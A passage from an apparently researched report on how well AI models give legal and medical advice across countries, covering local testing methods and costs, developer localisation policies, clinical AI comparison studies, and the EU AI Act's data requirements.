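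The guessing rate is the same in both countries, but when the model gives an answer, it is almost five times as likely to be wrong for a user in country B. The guessing rate could also be higher in B, for instance if the model has learned a neighbouring country's rule and applies it to B by mistake.

The same problem affects calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Suppose a model says it is 90% sure of its answers to all 1,000 questions in the opening example. It is right 87% of the time overall, so it looks well calibrated, but it is right on only 60% of the 100 questions outside the United States. A company that let the model answer alone whenever it was 90% sure would accept an error rate of 10% in the United States and 40% elsewhere.

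To check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy equally well in different countries, testers can ask for a confidence level with every answer, group the answers into a few confidence ranges, and compare accuracy in each range between countries. Even with 100 answers in a range, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so three ranges are usually more useful than ten because each contains more answers. Testers can also check whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, but this won't detect the error if it gives the same foreign rule every time.

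### A test for one new country

Suppose a company's model gives good advice to tenants in England, and the company wants to know whether it would do the same in Estonia. A reasonable test would have these steps:

1. **Choose the comparisons.** The company decides in advance how large a regional gap it would accept, and which Estonian lawyers would represent the local standard. It writes down both decisions before anyone sees a score.
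2. **Collect the problems.** Estonian and English lawyers choose 200 tenancy problems that arise in both countries, so that at least 155 remain after they remove unclear ones. Many should have different answers in the two countries, to expose a model that applies English law everywhere. Some problems should come from Estonian tenants, or the test will miss disputes that seldom arise in England.
3. **Write the answers.** A lawyer in each country writes a reference answer, with the legal provision and the date. A second lawyer checks it, and they record any disagreement.
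4. **Ask the questions.** The model answers each problem for England in English, for Estonia in English and for Estonia in Estonian. The first two answers show the effect of place with the language fixed. The last two show the effect of language with the place fixed. Neutral questions in both languages help to separate weak Estonian from missing knowledge.
5. **Test ordinary use.** The model answers again without the country's name, with and without web search, and several times under each condition. It also gives its confidence.
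6. **Have lawyers take the test.** Several Estonian lawyers who haven't seen the reference answers divide the problems among themselves. They can look things up, as they would at work.
7. **Grade blind.** Two lawyers grade each answer from step 4 and each lawyer's answer, without knowing who or what wrote it. An automated grader can handle step 5 if it agrees with the lawyers on Estonian answers.
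8. **Report each country separately.** The report gives the regional gap and the expert gap with their margins of error, and says whether each wrong answer came from English law, outdated Estonian law or neither.

Lawyers' time would be the main cost. The estimate below uses the 23 minutes per question that lawyers took in the American legal research study, but its other times are guesses.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
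| --- | --- | --- |
| Write reference answers | 400 answers, 30 minutes each | 200 |
| Check them | 400 answers, 10 minutes each | 67 |
| Take the test | 155 problems, 23 minutes each | 59 |
| Grade | 620 answers, two lawyers, 5 minutes each | 103 |
| Total | | 429 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to about $43,000, plus pay for a few more hours to settle disagreements. The model's answers should cost far less. Running GPT-4o on the whole of the original INCLUDE cost more than $1,000, or more than half a cent per question. A newer model that reasons and searches could cost many times that per question, but a few thousand answers would probably still cost much less than the lawyers.

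Collecting existing exam questions is much cheaper than writing new ones. Romanou and colleagues offered contributors $0.50 to $0.70 per collected question, plus small bonuses. Such questions could be a useful first check, but models may have seen them in training, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't show whether a model would give a tenant usable advice.

The full test could still miss small gaps and rare errors. With 155 pairs, it can detect a gap of 10 points but probably not one of 5, which would take about 626 pairs if a fifth of them differed. Rare errors are even harder to find. If none of the 155 Estonian answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost 2%, or about one tenant in 50. A national average can also hide poor advice for Russian-speaking tenants, unless the test includes questions in Russian.

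Like the vignettes in Rwanda and Kenya, the lawyers' problems include facts that a real tenant might leave out. The result also applies only to one version of the model and to the law on the day of the test. The company could keep 50 of the problems private and repeat them after each update, which would reveal a large decline in performance but not a small one.

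## Using one model in many jurisdictions

A man in Glasgow stopped repaying a loan from a local credit union five and a half years ago, and the lender has now written to him. He asks a chatbot what to do. In England, the lender would generally have six years to take him to court, so it could make sense to offer a repayment plan. In Scotland, such a debt generally ceases to exist after five years if the borrower hasn't paid anything or acknowledged it and the lender hasn't gone to court. A model that recommends the repayment plan would encourage him to pay money he no longer owes.

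An aligned model is one trained to act as its developers and users intend. The model in this example could well be aligned, even though its advice is wrong for Glasgow. The advice serves the man's aim of staying out of court, and it doesn't deceive him, because it gives the rule the model learned for the UK.

A model used in many places has to follow local law and custom, and it also has to have or find the local facts. It can do one without the other. A chatbot answering someone in Scotland could recommend a free Scottish advice service, in Scottish English, and still give the legal time limit that applies in England. In another country, a chatbot could give the right time limit but break a law that allows only lawyers to advise on it.

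### Developers' own rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats misaligned goals and execution errors, such as giving a wrong drug dose, as different risks. The Glasgow advice would also be an execution error if the man had said where he lived. If he hadn't, and the model assumed England, the mistake would be closer to a misaligned goal, a category that includes misunderstanding the task. For that risk, OpenAI recommends asking clarifying questions where appropriate.

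By default, OpenAI's models should give people information on legal, medical and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. Companies that build products on the models can change this default. The default makes sense in Glasgow, which has plenty of solicitors, but is less useful where there is no professional to consult. OpenAI's example replies to people at risk of suicide are similarly limited outside the United States, because they give the American crisis number and tell people elsewhere to check with their local health services.

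*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out OpenAI's policy on localisation and describes a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. Under the policy, localisation in OpenAI's own consumer products may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

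These rules mostly concern conduct. They would stop a government from ordering a flattering version of its history, at least if users weren't told. They presumably don't stop ChatGPT from giving different notice periods for Estonia and England, since both are facts about the country in question. But they include no standard for how accurate a localised model has to be about local law or medicine, and no description of how OpenAI would test this.

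Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude itself, explaining why Anthropic wants it to have certain values. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be open about how confident it is and to avoid flattening the world's diversity, but includes no localisation policy as specific as OpenAI's. A model that is open about its uncertainty would do less harm in Glasgow if it is in fact less certain about Scots law. It would not learn the Scottish time limit from either company's document.

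### Five options

A company or public body that wants to use one model in several jurisdictions has at least five ways to reduce local errors.

| Option | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the user's location | Answers for the wrong country | An extra question | Missing or mistaken local knowledge |
| Supply local documents | Missing rules, guidelines and news | Collecting and updating them | Unwritten practice, and mistakes in applying the documents |
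| Train or choose a local model | Weak local language and some missing knowledge | Training, and perhaps a weaker model overall | Facts that local text doesn't contain either |
| Limit use where tests are missing | Exposure to errors nobody has measured | Testing, and lost help in the meantime | Errors the tests miss |
| Have a local professional review answers | Errors the reviewer recognises | The professional's time | Errors the reviewer misses, and places with no reviewer |

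Asking for the location takes the least effort and should usually come first, because the other options depend on knowing the right place. Asking would be enough for the man in Glasgow if the model had learned the Scottish rule and had merely assumed he was in England, but not if it applied English law to Scotland anyway, the kind of mistake Allens found in answers about Australian law.

Supplying documents deals with that second problem better. The matching guideline corrected nearly half of the Gemini models' failures on International cases, and Chinese news removed the difference between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's share-price forecasts. The main drawback is that someone has to keep track of rule changes, replace old pages and make sure that a Scottish user doesn't get the English page. Medical answers were worse with the wrong guideline than with none. Some of the best sources may also be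 unavailable. AustLII, for example, bans the use of its judgments for AI retrieval.

Even with a perfect library, the model would still have to apply the rule. It could find the five-year period in the Scottish statute, but it would also have to ask whether the man had sent the lender a letter admitting the debt. A local adviser would probably ask this at once.

Review by a professional is the only one of the five that can add unwritten local knowledge to each answer, but it is expensive. If a lawyer who charges $100 an hour can check an answer in five minutes, each check costs about $8. Researching the question from scratch would cost about $38, based on the 23 minutes that lawyers averaged in Vals AI's American study. The saving disappears if the reviewer has to redo the research, and a reviewer who doesn't redo it may not notice that a well-written answer uses a foreign rule.

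Reviewers also need to know more than the person the model is helping. The health workers in Kano, for example, were poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes mistakes that OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for clinicians, made about medicines, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. A pharmacist would probably catch the dose from experience, but would have to open the study to catch the misread research.

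### Specialised systems

Specialised systems may not give better professional answers than general-purpose models. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models did better in all three parts of the study.

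The first part used 500 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* gives GPT's score as 94.2%. The second part used 500 tasks from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created. GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, and the two clinical tools scored 61–63%.

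*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Both tests are public, so the general-purpose models may have seen the answers in training, and three AI models did the grading. Peer reviewers had raised the first problem before publication, and the researchers responded by adding a third part with 100 questions that clinicians had asked at work. Twelve physicians, three per answer, rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, and they also favoured the general-purpose models.

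OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system for their own AI product and been refused. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, since only some of the 100 questions had been published. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed still found this third part the most convincing.

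A second study had the opposite result within weeks. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that American physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June. They compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search. The raters were 149 physicians from 36 states, each matched to questions in their own specialty. They saw two answers at a time, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five criteria. The score for each system was

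win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so length probably explains some of its low score. But length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's. A bigger concern is that OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers work for it. Only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the survey, and the preference for OpenEvidence was weaker among those without an OpenEvidence account.

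Newer general-purpose models can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies. OpenEvidence may have improved in the meantime. The source of the questions may also matter. According to Feng and colleagues, the *Nature Medicine* questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of system clinicians had chosen for their questions did better, possibly because clinicians send each tool the questions it handles well.

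But this can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used questions from HealthBench. Their physicians preferred OpenEvidence on those too, by 14.1 points for accuracy, even though it had trailed the general-purpose models by 14 to 25 points on HealthBench in the earlier study. Unless OpenEvidence had changed greatly, the grading method must matter a lot. A hospital choosing between systems would learn more from having its own doctors compare answers to its own questions than from either study's result. The exam scores are already out of date, since *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a newer OpenEvidence model got every licensing-exam question right.

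Neither clinical tool specialises in a particular country's medicine. The physicians who rated OpenEvidence were all American, and Feng and colleagues excluded questions in other languages, so neither study shows what a hospital in Kenya should buy.

### Locally trained models

The evidence for locally trained models is thinner. In one of the fairer examples in their favour, researchers at Preferred Networks, a Japanese company, further trained a Chinese model with 72 billion weights on Japanese medical text in 2025. It scored 86.8% on questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, compared with 86.6% for GPT-4o. That is practically a tie with a model that is now old, and an exam can't show how well either would advise a patient. But the result does show that, with local training, a model that a hospital could run itself can match a leading commercial one.

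Medical training has also helped in narrower tasks. Google's MedGemma did better than much larger general-purpose models on some medical images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. Its smallest version needed about 500 times less computation than the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. Results are weaker for text, where *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models other than MedGemma did no better than several general-purpose ones. The researchers caution that the models also differed in age and size, so this isn't evidence that medical training fails.

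A country could avoid choosing between the two by adding a specialised part to a general-purpose model, such as the legal retrieval model that improved answers about criminal law in Victoria. This is much cheaper than training a frontier model. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can train one. It has an interest in saying so, since it wants governments to adapt its models instead of building their own, but it seems right about the cost.

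### Whether to withhold a weaker model

Limiting a model to places where somebody has tested it would exclude many places, because testing is expensive. The test of Estonian tenancy advice, which covers one subject in one country, would cost about $43,000. At that rate, testing ten subjects in 50 countries would cost about $21.5 million. Repeating all the tests for a new model would cost about $4 million if the law hadn't changed, because lawyers would only have to grade the new model's answers. A large AI company could afford this, but a small one or a health ministry would have to choose a few subjects.

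When a model has done worse in one country than elsewhere, or hasn't been tested there, the argument for withholding it is that people can't tell which answers are wrong, and those with the least access to professionals are the least able to check. A model's errors can also reach more people than one person's. An adviser in Glasgow who misremembers a time limit harms her own clients, but a popular model that has learned the wrong limit may give the same bad advice to everyone in Scotland who asks.

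The argument against withholding models is that going without advice also harms people. A health worker with no doctor to call still has to treat the child, and a tenant who doesn't know the deadline may miss it. In Rwanda and Kenya, senior doctors rated models above local clinicians on written cases, so a rule that withheld models wherever they do worse than in the United States could remove advice that is better than the local alternative. People can also turn to another chatbot when a product is withheld, and that chatbot may have had even less local testing.

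A simple calculation helps to show when each argument is stronger. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *b* the benefit of a right answer and *h* the harm of a wrong one, both compared with getting no advice. The model does more good than harm if

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently *h*/*b* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

A model that is right 90% of the time does more good than harm overall if a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 60% accuracy, the limit is 1.5 times. A model that is much less accurate in one country may therefore still be worth offering there for low-stakes questions, such as how to word a complaint to a landlord. Even 90% accuracy might be far too low for questions about a newborn's drug dose, where a mistake could kill.

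This is a reason to limit particular tasks rather than ban a model's use in whole countries. In a country where it hasn't tested the model, a company could let it explain how tenancy disputes work but have it direct people to the official page for deadlines. The company could let the model give drug doses only if it uses a local formulary (the official list of medicines and how to use them) and a clinician checks the dose.

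The calculation depends on *b*, which is hard to measure. High ratings for written advice don't establish *b*, because the trial in Kenyan clinics found no clear benefit to patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks there isn't enough evidence that any of these medical systems improve outcomes for patients. The comparison also changes where people have alternatives. In a city with free legal clinics, a model that keeps people from visiting one could do harm even if most of its answers are right.

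### Rules on local data

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that directly address whether an AI system suits the place where people use it. Article 10(4) requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to take into account, as far as the system's purpose requires, features "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting.

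High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide which emergency patients to treat first, or help courts research and apply the law. AI in medical devices that an outside body has to approve is also high-risk. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk just because someone could use it for these things, and it has separate obligations under the act. A chatbot that tells the public about tenancy law would normally fall outside Article 10(4), even though bad local advice could cost a tenant hundreds of euros.

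The act originally applied these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 10(4) before December 2027.

Compliance could be awkward for a company that builds, say, a research tool for Estonian courts on top of an American model. The company can test the tool on Estonian cases, but it can't inspect most of the text the model was trained on. It would presumably have to rely on its own tests and on whatever the model's developer discloses.

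Outside Europe, the closest equivalent is guidance on medical devices. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published ten principles for good machine learning practice. Two of these are that the data should represent the device's intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and that developers should test devices under clinically relevant conditions. The principles aren't binding, and they apply to medical devices rather than to chatbots in general.

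Representative patient data isn't enough to show that a model suits a place. The woman in the statin example would be the same patient in Boston and in Leeds, but the two countries' guidelines recommend different treatment. A developer could include thousands of women like her in its data and still train the model on the wrong country's answer. Article 10(4) is better suited to this problem, because a "setting" can include the guidelines local doctors follow as well as the patients they see.
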